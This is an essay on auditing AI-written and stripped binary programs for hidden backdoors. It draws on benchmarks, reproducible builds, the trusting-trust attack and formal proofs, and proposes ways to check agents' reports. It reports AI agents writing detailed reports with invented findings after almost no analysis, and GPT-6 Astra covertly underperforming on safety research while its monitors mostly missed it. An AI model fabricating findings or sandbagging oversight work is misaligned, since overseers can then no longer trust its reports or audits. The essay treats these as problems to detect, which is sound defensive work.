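*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński et al., 2026) describes a test that is closer to an audit. The software company Quesma developed the benchmark, BinaryAudit, with Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector, the group that investigated the Newag trains. The team added backdoors to open-source network programs, such as a web server and a login server, then compiled and stripped them. In most of the tasks, an agent has to decide whether a binary contains a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that holds it. Some of the binaries are clean.

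Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in February 2026, found 49% of the backdoors. The team had not tried hard to hide them and thought a skilled reverse engineer would find them relatively easily, but did not test this on people. Across all models, 28% of verdicts on clean binaries were false alarms.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar false positive rate, failing about a quarter of its runs on the eight clean binaries, according to Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* (2026). Nearly all of these failures involved two copies of the login server Dropbear, and the model failed every run on one of them. This may be because code that handles passwords looks more suspicious.

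One of the missed backdoors was in dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses to devices. The team had added seven lines that take text from an incoming message and run it as a command. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but treated this as dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts and moved on without checking where the command came from. Knowledge of the original program usually helps an analyst, but here it led the model to mistake the backdoor for a normal feature.

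The same model found this backdoor in other runs. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview* (2026) shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro found it every time, in about three minutes and for 16 cents.

In late November 2026, the highest detection rate on the benchmark's leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, was still 49%, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro with a false positive rate of 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest effort setting found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, but it was tested on only eight clean binaries, about three times each, so its true false positive rate could be as high as 12%. At its normal setting, it found only 9% of the backdoors.

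None of these leading scores comes from a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between 49% on BinaryAudit and 88% on SRE-Bench therefore reflects both newer models and a different kind of task, and the figures don't show how much each contributes.

A search is still probably harder than a set task, because an agent working on the SRE-Bench game knows that there is something to find, as the people in the earlier experiments did. An agent auditing a binary may find nothing because the program is clean or because it looked in the wrong place. Even BinaryAudit gives agents a hint by asking about backdoors, whereas an auditor might have to notice one while checking something else.

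Newer agents can find flaws that nobody has described to them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security company Irregular, describes how the model reverse-engineered parts of an up-to-date mobile device. The model found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. It tested the method on its own data before using it on the target message. A discovery like this is strong evidence of ability, but it does not show how many other flaws the agent missed.

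### Checking an agent's report

An agent can write a detailed report without having done the work. In the experiment by Doria and colleagues, 17 of the 90 ordinary runs scored zero. In 12 of these, the agent made at most two meaningful tool calls, then wrote a full report with invented claims. Only open-weight models did this, and the three best models never scored zero. But a reader without the answers could not have told from the text alone which reports to trust.

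The quickest check is to compare the report with the log of the agent's actions. If the agent never opened a function it describes in detail, the reviewer can reject that part of the report without reading any code. The log has to come from the system that ran the tools, since an agent that invents findings could also invent an account of how it found them. This check would probably have caught those 12 reports, but not the mistake about dnsmasq, because the agent had opened the right function.

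For claims that pass, the reviewer can ask for an address and look at the code there. If an agent reports that `check_login` accepts a fixed password, it should be able to point to the text `svc-7731` at `2004`, the comparison at `11bd` and the jump at `11c4`. A reviewer who can read decompiled code could confirm this in a few minutes, far less time than finding the backdoor would take. For dnsmasq, the reviewer would also have to ask where the command came from, because the function alone did not show whether it was harmless.

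Running the program is better still when the report predicts something observable. A tester can send `svc-7731` to the imaginary device and see whether it opens a session. Running programs would also expose some false alarms. On one clean binary, Gemini 3 Pro reported that an option for setting a time limit would run any command a user entered as its value. The program checks that the value is a number and never runs it, which a tester could have found by trying the option on an isolated machine.

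When an agent reports that a program is clean, a tester has no specific prediction to try. But a person or another agent can use the log to find and read the functions that the first agent never opened. Repeating the analysis may also help, because Claude Opus 4.6 found some backdoors in only one or two of three runs. However, several runs of the same model may all miss the same backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6 missed one in the web server lighttpd, which Quesma lists as `lighttpd-backdoor-detect-open`, in every run.

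The reviewer can also test the agent on a similar program whose source is available, by adding backdoors to some copies and leaving others clean, as in BinaryAudit. The reviewer can then estimate how often the agent misses a backdoor and how often it raises a false alarm. These estimates apply only to backdoors like the planted ones, and an attacker may use a method the reviewer did not think of.

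## An estimate of the auditing capacity that remains without source

A reviewer's auditing capacity is the number of correct judgments the reviewer can make per hour of work. Someone without the source may get fewer answers right, take longer over each one, or both. This formula combines the two losses:

```
                   score without source      time with source
share retained  =  --------------------  x  -------------------
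                    score with source       time without source
```

Suppose a reviewer with a program's source answers eight of ten questions correctly in two hours, and an equally skilled reviewer with only the stripped binary answers six in five hours. The share of auditing capacity that remains without source is 6/8 × 2/5, or 30%.

To measure all four terms, researchers would have to randomly give comparable reviewers either the source or the binary and ask both groups the same questions. They should subtract points for false accusations, include some harmless programs, and count the hours spent by people who give up. None of the experiments on people described so far did this, so an estimate has to draw on studies that varied something else.

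It also helps to look at the two fractions separately, because hiring more reviewers can make up for lost time but won't recover a fact that the binary doesn't contain.

### What reviewers find when they have the source

People miss many flaws even in readable code. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, includes a study in which researchers hired 30 people to review a web application with seven known flaws by hand. Nobody found all seven. The reviewers' effectiveness was low overall and varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted it. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

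Instructions can make a large difference. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly working software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java with two planted flaws. The code wrote a user's unencrypted password to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 19 found the first and 25 found the second. The average detection rate was 12% without the instruction and 54% with it. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws, so specialists may do much better, but two people are too few to estimate a rate.

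People who review AI-written code may behave more like the first group. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants in 14 coding sessions caught security flaws that the task had not mentioned, and one of them did so by asking the AI. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. The score with source may therefore be closer to 12% than to 54% in everyday work.

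AI reviewers find more of the flaws in short pieces of source code. *CT0* (2026) reports that a two-stage AI system detected 114 of 120 vulnerable Java test cases (95%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 131 harmless ones (15%). In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs they had written, all with mathematically proven flaws, and flagged 70 (79%).

These tests mostly concern well-known kinds of flaws. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. For bugs that required knowledge of the program's field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Source code often doesn't explain what a program is supposed to do, so a reviewer who has it can still fail on questions of design and purpose.

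Analysts' reading speed when they have source varies at least as much as their accuracy. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners up to ten minutes for each of four Python files, which averaged 77 lines. Anyone who finished a file of average length in that time read at least 460 lines an hour. The team planted faults in the files but did not score whether people found them. Humans wrote all the code, but labels attributed parts of it to an AI. Practitioners spent longer on the parts labeled as AI-written, up to 60% longer where the code was complex, but did not examine them more thoroughly.

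A full security audit is much slower. *Bugdar* (2025), a paper on an AI review tool, cites internal data on two security engineers who spent ten days on 10,000 lines of source and still missed some flaws. That is about 63 lines per person per hour, assuming eight-hour days. The paper also gives a rate of 0.11 lines a second, or about 400 an hour, which is too fast for the audit to have taken ten working days. The tool's developers wanted to show that human review is slow, so the figure is only a rough guide.

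### Filling in the formula from partial comparisons

The Java experiments by Ceccato's team provide all four terms of the formula, but only for the loss of names, because they replaced every name and left the types and structure intact. For PhD students answering questions, the formula gives 61%/61% × 4.8/12.5, or about 39%. For master's students it gives 25%. The shares for changing the code are 31% and 37%. A stripped binary also lacks most type information, so the same students would probably have retained less. Professionals might have retained more, because they are used to reading code without names.

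Doria and colleagues measured how AI agents scored with and without source on the two small programs, RPC and Secrets. Averaged over all nine models, the score without source was 80% of the score with source on RPC and 86% on Secrets. For the three best models, the figures were 96% and 99%.

The paper reports how much code the agents opened with source, but not how long they took. With source, the best three agents opened 73% as many functions in RPC as they did without it, and 46% as many in Secrets. If source reduced their time in the same proportion, they retained about 70% of their auditing capacity without it on RPC and 45% on Secrets. If source saved them no time, they retained nearly all of their capacity. These shares could be much lower on harder questions.

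### How long a larger program would take

Reading rates offer another way to estimate how much working without source slows analysts. The lowest rate comes from the 2016 malware experiment, at 39 minutes per function. That is at most 231 lines an hour using the function length that Mattei and colleagues gave, but only 18 to 106 using the lengths that Zhang and colleagues list.

The rates from the 2026 comparison are higher. The ten people in Doria and colleagues' human reference group averaged 75.0 minutes on RPC (427 lines of source) and 46.6 minutes on Secrets (461 lines).

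| Program | Lines of source per hour | Hours for 16,900 lines |
|---|---|---|
| RPC | 342 | 49 |
| Secrets | 594 | 28 |

Programs in SRE-Bench, the test with larger private programs, average 16,900 lines. At these rates, one analyst would need roughly four to six working days to go through a program of that size.

Some of this speed probably came from AI, because about half of all participants had AI help on each program. The share was probably higher in the reference groups, because they consist of the people who scored the most points per minute, and AI help nearly doubled that rate for novices. On RPC, the 24 experts in the experiment by Basque and colleagues averaged 65 minutes, ten minutes less than the reference group, but they understood less.

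Scaling these times in proportion to program size gives too low an estimate for a larger program, because the parts of a program affect one another. RPC and Secrets have 26 functions each. With functions of similar length, a program of 16,900 lines would have about 1,000. It would be about 40 times as long as either program but have about 1,500 times as many pairs of functions that could interact. Most pairs never do, but an analyst has to find out which ones matter.

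People also have more to remember in a larger program. Even in the small ones, experts returned to each function more than nine times on average, and went back to longer functions more often. If, for illustration, doubling a program's size multiplied the time by 2.3 instead of 2, the estimates would rise to 103 and 59 hours. Nobody has measured how analysts' time grows with program size.

An analyst with a narrow question could skip much of a larger program and finish sooner, but an auditor looking for any hidden function can't safely do that.

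The estimates also don't measure how long an audit takes. At the pace of the two engineers in *Bugdar*, 16,900 lines would take 270 hours of work even with the source. This doesn't mean that people audit faster without source, because the engineers were looking for any flaw in the code, while the analysts had one question to answer and could stop when they were satisfied. A reading rate from one study therefore can't be used to calculate how long the task in another would take with source.

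### Most alarms are false when backdoors are rare

An auditor also needs to know how much to trust a verdict, which depends on how common backdoors are. On the leaderboard of Quesma's BinaryAudit benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a detection rate of 49% and a false positive rate of 17%. If 1% of programs contained a backdoor, then out of 10,000 programs the model would flag 49 of the 100 with a backdoor and 1,683 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 49 of the 1,732 flagged programs, or 2.8%, would contain a backdoor.

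A clean verdict would not be very informative either. The model would clear 8,268 programs, 51 of which would have a backdoor, so a clean verdict would lower a program's risk only from 1% to 0.6%.

The next table repeats the calculation with other rates, again assuming that 1% of programs have a backdoor. Only the first two rows come from tests on backdoors. The experts' rates come from the malware classification game, and those for *CT0* from ordinary security flaws.

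| Reviewer | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flagged programs with a backdoor | Cleared programs with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, binaries | 49% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting, binaries | 46% | 12% (upper limit) | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Human experts, sandbox reports | 85% | 26% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| *CT0*, source code | 95% | 15% | 6.2% | 0.06% |
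| Imaginary reviewer | 90% | 1% | 48% | 0.1% |

GPT-5.2-Codex raised no false alarms in its few tests on clean binaries, so the table uses the upper limit of its false-alarm rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has the same detection rate as Gemini 3.1 Pro but raises more false alarms, and only 1.9% of the programs it flags would have a backdoor.

Reducing false alarms would increase the share of alarms that are real more than finding more backdoors would. If Gemini 3.1 Pro found every backdoor but still wrongly flagged 17% of clean programs, 5.6% of its alarms would be real. If it still found only 49% of backdoors but wrongly flagged 1% of clean programs, 33% of its alarms would be real.

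The share of alarms that are real also depends on the assumption that 1% of programs have a backdoor. If one program in 1,000 had one, 0.3% of the model's alarms would be real, and if one in ten did, 24% would be. The model is therefore more useful for programs that someone already has a reason to suspect.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If the second reviewer had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, 7.7% of the programs that both flagged would have a backdoor, but both would flag only 24% of the programs with backdoors. In practice, their mistakes would probably overlap, so a second reviewer would help even less.

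The time spent on false alarms depends on how a reviewer checks each one. If an agent gives an address that a person can check in half an hour, the 1,732 alarms would take 866 hours, or about 18 hours for each backdoor found. If the person had to read every flagged program for 28 hours, the alarms would take almost 1,000 hours for each backdoor found.

The false positive rate also depends on what counts as an alarm. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), AI agents reviewed source code changes before and after developers had fixed a known flaw. No agent reported that flaw in a fixed version. But even when an agent's only finding on the flawed version was correct, it reported other problems in the fixed version about half the time. Some of these problems may have been real, but someone would have to check them.

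A wider search makes this worse. A more elaborate setup found six flaws that the agents had missed when they reviewed the code directly, but each of the six reports that identified them contained more than a dozen findings.

### Ranges for behavior, design and purpose

The ranges below are estimates for programs that nobody has deliberately obfuscated. Each compares human reviewers without source to human reviewers with it, or current AI agents without source to the same agents with it.

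| What the reviewer has to establish | People alone | AI agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior: what the code does | 15–50% | 45–95% | Partly data, from small programs |
| Design: how it is meant to work | 10–35% | 25–70% | Mostly judgment |
| Purpose: why it is there | 0–20% | 0–40% | Judgment |

For behavior, the range for people is based on the 25–39% in the Java experiments. The lower end allows for missing types and awkward decompiled code, and the upper end allows for professionals' experience. Both adjustments are matters of judgment. The range for agents is based on the results on RPC and Secrets, and it is wide mainly because data on time is missing. These estimates for agents could be too high for large programs.

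The best evidence on how well people recover design comes from students, who retained 31–37% of their capacity to change a Java program correctly, a task that requires some understanding of how the program works. Compiled C loses more of its design than Java does, so the estimated range extends down to 10%.

The range for agents relies on a weaker comparison, between tests that used different programs and different kinds of flaw, so it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. A detection rate of 49% in binaries is 52–62% of the rates AI reviewers achieved with source in *CT0* and *Broken by Default*. Combining that ratio with the possible loss of time on RPC and Secrets gives 24–45%. The upper end of the range is above 45% because newer models are much better at analyzing binaries.

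No experiment provides the figures needed to estimate how much of an auditor's ability to judge purpose remains without source. An auditor normally has to understand a program's design before judging why someone built it that way, so the share retained for purpose is unlikely to exceed the share for design. The share for purpose can be zero if the only evidence was a comment, as in `check_login`. If the decisive evidence is outside the code, such as a record of who asked for a change, the main loss is the extra time needed to understand the design. Even a low share may mean a small absolute loss, because auditors often can't determine the purpose with the source either.

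These percentages do not show whether a person or an agent is the better auditor. On RPC and Secrets, the best agents covered about 2,400 lines an hour without source, roughly five times the minimum pace of the practitioners who read short Python files. An agent that loses half its capacity without source may therefore still answer more set questions per hour than a person who has it.

Researchers could replace part of the guesswork by repeating Basque and colleagues' experiment with source for half the participants. This would take fairly little work, because Basque and colleagues have released their experimental platform and the source of both programs is public. The results would supply all four terms for people, at least for the behavior of small programs and some of their design.

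## Overseeing AI agents whose output people cannot read

AI agents already write programs that people run without reading closely. Some of the best-documented examples are kernels, small programs that each carry out one step of an AI model's calculations on a specialized chip. Developers can compare a kernel's results with those of a slower program they trust, so they have little need to understand the kernel before using it.

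OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes kernels for Jalapeño, the first chip the company designed itself. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than experts' existing code. The Next Web reports that Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, said his team's agents had rebuilt software resembling CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, for another chip company in about ten hours, whereas CUDA took years to build.

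### A kernel that its owners could not explain

Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* that engineers at OpenAI could not explain the code of one of their own kernels. The kernel performs multi-head latent attention (MLA), a memory-saving method used in DeepSeek's models. The account comes from an interview that Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gave to Mansour Karam of Fireside Alpha. Nanos recalled that the engineers who scrolled through the code with him knew a lot about the hardware and the concepts but, in his words, "just have no idea" what the kernel did.

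Nanos had also co-written a long article about the chip, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), which describes kernels of up to about 3,000 lines, written in a style close to assembly. The article doesn't mention anyone failing to explain a kernel. It reports that OpenAI had no MLA kernels until it tested DeepSeek's model, and that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote them without the kernel engineers stepping in. That makes the story plausible, because perhaps nobody at the company had needed to study the code before the visitors arrived.

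Still, this is one visitor's recollection, and scrolling through code with guests is a poor test of whether anyone could understand it. At the pace of the two security engineers in *Bugdar*, 3,000 lines would take one person about 48 hours. Nobody has reported how much of the code a kernel specialist could understand after a week.

### Unreadable source and missing source

The kernel that the engineers could not explain has source code. OpenAI programs Jalapeño in Gluon, a language built on Triton, which programmers use to write kernels for graphics processors. A reviewer who can't follow a Gluon kernel can still compare two versions of it line by line, or ask another agent for a clearer version and check that both give the same results. Someone who has only a stripped binary first has to recover a text version of the code.

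Some agents now do a compiler's job. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra readable Triton kernels and had it write PTX, a text form of low-level instructions for Nvidia's chips. On 12 common kernels and ten from recent research, the generated code ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of code from Triton's own compiler. It used more than 100 instruction variants absent from the compiler's output. People can still review the Triton source, but they can no longer assume that a well-tested compiler translated it for the chip.

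At a meeting of his company xAI, Elon Musk predicted that by the end of 2026 people wouldn't bother with coding, because "the AI will just create the binary directly" (quoted in Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers?*). With less than a month of the year left, this has not happened beyond experiments and demonstrations. According to Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026), AI writes most of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, but developers merge source code rather than binaries. On the llmtobinary web page *an AI writes the machine code*, a model does write programs byte by byte, but for an imaginary processor that runs in the visitor's browser.

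The best evidence that models could do more comes from *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), which asked six models to change small programs by editing their bits, such as by raising a threshold from 56 to 84. The models had no tools and one attempt. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw a program only as zeros and ones, without a disassembly, it made the right change in 491 of 500 runs. Some prompts also included source code, but the pattern was the same without it. Four of the other models failed most of their runs even with a disassembly.

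These programs came from 10 to 15 lines of C and a short set of support functions, and no change needed more than 49 bytes. The study did not cover writing a whole application this way, which would be a much larger task.

### Whether programs still need to be readable

Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, argues for giving up on readable programs in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026). He thinks models write tidy code today only because they learned from code that people wrote. Chess programs also began by imitating people, but after playing millions of games against themselves, they started making moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects models trained for results to find shortcuts that work well but are very hard to read. Programs would become "algorithmic objects", which people test from the outside and examine inside only with great effort. AI tools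 would establish whether these programs are correct and safe.

He also argues that readability is losing its main use. Programmers choose clear names and write comments so that a colleague can change the code later, but people can always ask the AI that wrote a program to analyze or modify it. Employers already rely on code they haven't read: they estimate a programmer's skill, use the code and ask for a repair if it breaks.

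The maintenance argument is convincing for a program's behavior, since the best agents hardly needed source to identify the facts they were asked to find in two small binaries. It is weaker for the program's purpose. An employee who returned to a program after a year would at least remember the assignment. An agent would have the code, but unless somebody kept a record of the original work, it would have no more information about why the code was written than an outside analyst.

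The chess comparison also depends on clear code being slower, which it doesn't have to be. Hazy Research (2025), a group at Stanford, wrote readable kernels of about 500 lines for AMD's chips that were faster on average than all of the company's own versions. In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, the AI's largest gains came from rearranging calculations in ways that Triton's compiler doesn't. But four simple kernels ran within about 1% of the speed of the compiler's versions, so there is no reason to replace the compiler for kernels like those.

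On the other side, engrlog's *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* argues from history. In the 1950s Grace Hopper showed that a program could translate symbolic code into machine instructions, which cut a month of manual coding to five minutes. In engrlog's view, Musk wants to undo that. But Hopper's invention saved human labor that an agent able to write bytes directly doesn't need, so the history alone does little to show that agents shouldn't write binaries.

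Cost and ease of review are better reasons to keep source. Triton's compiler takes milliseconds, whereas Costa's team spent roughly $5 to $12 on model use for each convolution or matrix multiplication. Source also makes changes easier for a reviewer to see. In one of Chacón Sartori's tasks, a short check for division by zero changed 49 bytes of the executable. By the rough ranges estimated earlier, people without source keep at most half of their ability to judge even what a program does.

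An organization can require agents to write readable source, but it also has to know that the program it runs was built from that source.

### Rebuilding the program from its source

Suppose an agent delivers a binary for the login device that still contains the comparison to `svc-7731`, along with source code that omits it. A reviewer who reads only the source will approve the program. The reviewer can catch the difference by compiling the source and comparing the result with the delivered binary. The two would not match, because the new binary would lack the instructions from `11b3` to `11c4`. This check requires a reproducible build, in which the same source, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. Developers usually have to remove timestamps and other accidental differences to make a build reproducible.

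If a binary rebuilt from source matches the original, the reviewer can apply what they learned from the source to the binary. The match doesn't show whether the source is safe, and it depends on everyone starting from the right files. Someone who rebuilt the backdoored version of XZ Utils from the same release package would have reproduced the backdoor.

A match can also hide a corrupt compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), and his example happens to be a login program:

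1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a second password.
2. The attacker makes another change so that, whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes to that version.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the result as the official compiler, and then restores the original source.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the corrupt compiler still builds a login program that accepts a second password. Two reviewers who use that compiler will get identical files, so a reproducible build won't expose the attack.

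David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The reviewer first compiles the official compiler's source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source prescribes, though its machine instructions differ from the official compiler's. The reviewer then compiles the same source again with the new compiler. If nobody has tampered with the official compiler, the resulting file should be identical to it. The attack escapes detection only if someone has corrupted both compilers in a compatible way.

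Even a compiler that no one has tampered with can miscompile a program, producing code that doesn't do what the source specifies. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI to look for these bugs. The search cost about $10,000 in an afternoon, but within days Lebar estimated that newer tools might find each serious bug for a fifth of the cost. An agent that knew of such a bug could, in principle, write source code that looks harmless but compiles into a flawed program.

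None of these comparisons works if an AI model replaces the compiler, because a model may write a different program each time. When Costa's team repeated the same convolution task five times, the best results ran 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as Triton's version. A reviewer who repeated the process would get another working kernel with different bytes, and would need another way to show that it does what the source specifies.

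### Testing programs without reading them

Developers accept most AI-written kernels on the basis of tests. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* runs each kernel on several sets of random inputs and compares the results with those of a standard implementation. It also rejects code that contains known shortcuts, because a kernel could otherwise pass by, for example, calling the standard implementation instead of doing the calculation itself.

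Kernels suit this kind of testing unusually well because the right answer is available for any input and most kernels treat all numbers in much the same way. Whole-system tests can also help. Shan and colleagues confirmed that models running on Jalapeño did about as well on a set of school mathematics problems as on Nvidia's chips. A badly wrong attention kernel would probably have lowered the Jalapeño scores.

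If a million random tests all succeed, a tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs of the same kind. That is good enough for many accidental errors but gives almost no protection against a trigger that somebody chose. Random guesses will in practice never include `svc-7731`, and a tester trying every eight-character password in order, at a million a second, would need about 105 years to get through half of them.

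This is a problem for Shavit's comparison with physical objects. A physicist can generalize from a sample of measurements because nobody has arranged for nature to behave differently in one particular case. Somebody may have arranged this in a program, and a program can also behave well because it detects that it is running in a test environment.

Testers can miss accidental errors simply because they don't think of the right input. Ten of Claude Opus 5.5's 11 failures in the bit-editing experiment were one bit away from the compiler's version. On the processor in that study, a single bit separates an instruction that compares signed numbers from one that treats every number as positive. The two give the same result unless a number is negative. The tests in the experiment caught the errors, but someone testing a count of failed logins might never try a negative number.

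### Proving that a program has a property

A proof can cover every input, including ones nobody would think to try, and people don't have to read it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At 460 lines an hour, the minimum pace of the practitioners who finished short Python files, one person would need more than 18 years of full-time work to read it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) certified the proof as correct after several independent checks.

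People still had to confirm that the computer had checked the right statement. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have agreed since 1859 on what it claims, and Lean can express it in a few lines using existing definitions. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do.

Developers therefore usually start with properties that any program should have. In a project Anthropic describes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs. Such work used to be too expensive for most software. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error,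 as long as they do one thing at a time and their inputs are no larger than a set size.

The function `check_login` would pass a similar check, because its array is large enough for any password it can receive. The proof would need one assumption, that the rest of the program has already confirmed that each message is as long as its length byte indicates. A computer could then certify that the function is free of memory errors, but the function would still accept `svc-7731`.

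To expose the backdoor, someone has to ask for a different property:

```
for every message m and stored password s:
    if check_login(m, s) returns LOGIN_OK,
    then the password in m is equal to s
```

This property is false for the original function, which accepts a message containing `svc-7731` whatever the stored password is. An agent that tried to prove it would fail, and the failed attempt would probably expose the extra comparison. A reviewer who reads these three lines and has a checked proof of them can rule out a second password without reading the function's source or machine code. But if the reviewer never thinks to ask about passwords, a proof about memory will not reveal the second one. If an agent writes both the program and the property, a person should at least read the property.

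A reviewer can refuse any program that comes without a proof, so the agent has to write a program it can prove correct. Rice's theorem does not rule out this kind of review.

A proof can also do what a reproducible build can't when an AI model has replaced the compiler. Costa's team used Volta, a tool that tries to prove that a PTX program performs the same calculation as the Triton version. With such a proof, people can review the readable source and leave the PTX unread. At first this came at a high price. The table gives the speed of the AI's best kernels on one Nvidia chip, relative to the output of Triton's compiler:

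| Kernel | Accepted after tests | Accepted after proof |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix-vector multiplication | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| FlashAttention | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Convolution | 1.35 | 0.77 |

The results were slow mostly because Volta did not support many of the chip's fastest instructions. After the team added support for them, Volta could verify the AI's unrestricted code for 10 of the 12 common kernels and 6 of the 10 recent ones. The extension also increased the amount of code that must be correct for Volta's verdicts to be reliable, from 42,000 lines to 60,000. Costa and colleagues warn that each newly supported instruction could introduce an error.

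Volta also treats the chip's rounded numbers as exact, so its proofs don't cover rounding errors. And it can't handle programs that choose between paths depending on their input. Few kernels need to do that, but nearly all other programs do, including any that checks a password.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can read far more code than people and don't need a formal statement of what to look for. The best agents are already very good at well-defined tasks on binaries, but they are less proven at searching for a backdoor that may not exist.

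AI models may also be harder than people to mislead with names. Costa's team gave GPT-6 Astra a kernel named ReLU whose comments described GELU, a different function. Two other kernels looked like well-known algorithms but had small changes, such as subtraction instead of the usual addition. In all three cases the model followed what the code did. By contrast, many people relied on DIRTY's wrong labels for `postorder`. However, these are only three examples, and the model was translating the code, not looking for anything suspicious in it.

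A capable AI reviewer may still not do its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research on making models more capable, but about 10% when described as safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap.

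OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful results. It did not find the exact cause, and its monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior.

These were coding tasks, so they don't establish that the model would be careless as a reviewer. But auditing another agent's code is safety work, and a model's score on a benchmark that looks like an ordinary technical exercise may overstate how well it would do on a real audit. To check, an organization could adapt OpenAI's method by planting the same flaws in two sets of programs, describing one job as routine maintenance and the other as oversight of an AI agent, and comparing how many flaws the model finds in each. The comparison would be less reliable with a model that can recognize a test.

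Organizations should also avoid having a model review its own work. A model that misunderstood the request while writing the program would probably misunderstand it the same way during the review. A different company's model is less likely to make the same mistake, although many models learn from much of the same code.

### The agent's own explanation

The easiest alternative to reading a program is to ask the agent that wrote it. Its answer may be the only account of why the code takes one approach and not another, but it may be false. In the tests on RPC and Secrets, some agents wrote full reports on programs they had hardly looked at. An agent's record of its reasoning is also becoming less useful as a check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

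An explanation of behavior is more useful if the agent has to give it in a form that someone can check. For an unreadable kernel, the agent could write a slow, simple version in a few dozen lines and a proof that both always give the same result. A person could then read the simple version with some confidence, because the proof would fail if the agent had left something out. Without a proof, the reviewer could only run both versions on the same inputs, and would probably miss behavior that only rare inputs trigger.

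Explanations of purpose are harder to check. If an agent says that the password `svc-7731` is there for a factory test, no proof about the function can confirm it. The reviewer could ask the factory whether it uses such a test, or look for the password in the agent's original instructions.

But unlike a malware analyst, someone who commissions a program can send it back. They can tell the agent to remove the second password without knowing whether it was a leftover, a misunderstanding or sabotage, and then ask for a proof that only the stored password works. They would still need to know why the second password was there to decide whether to trust the agent with the next program.
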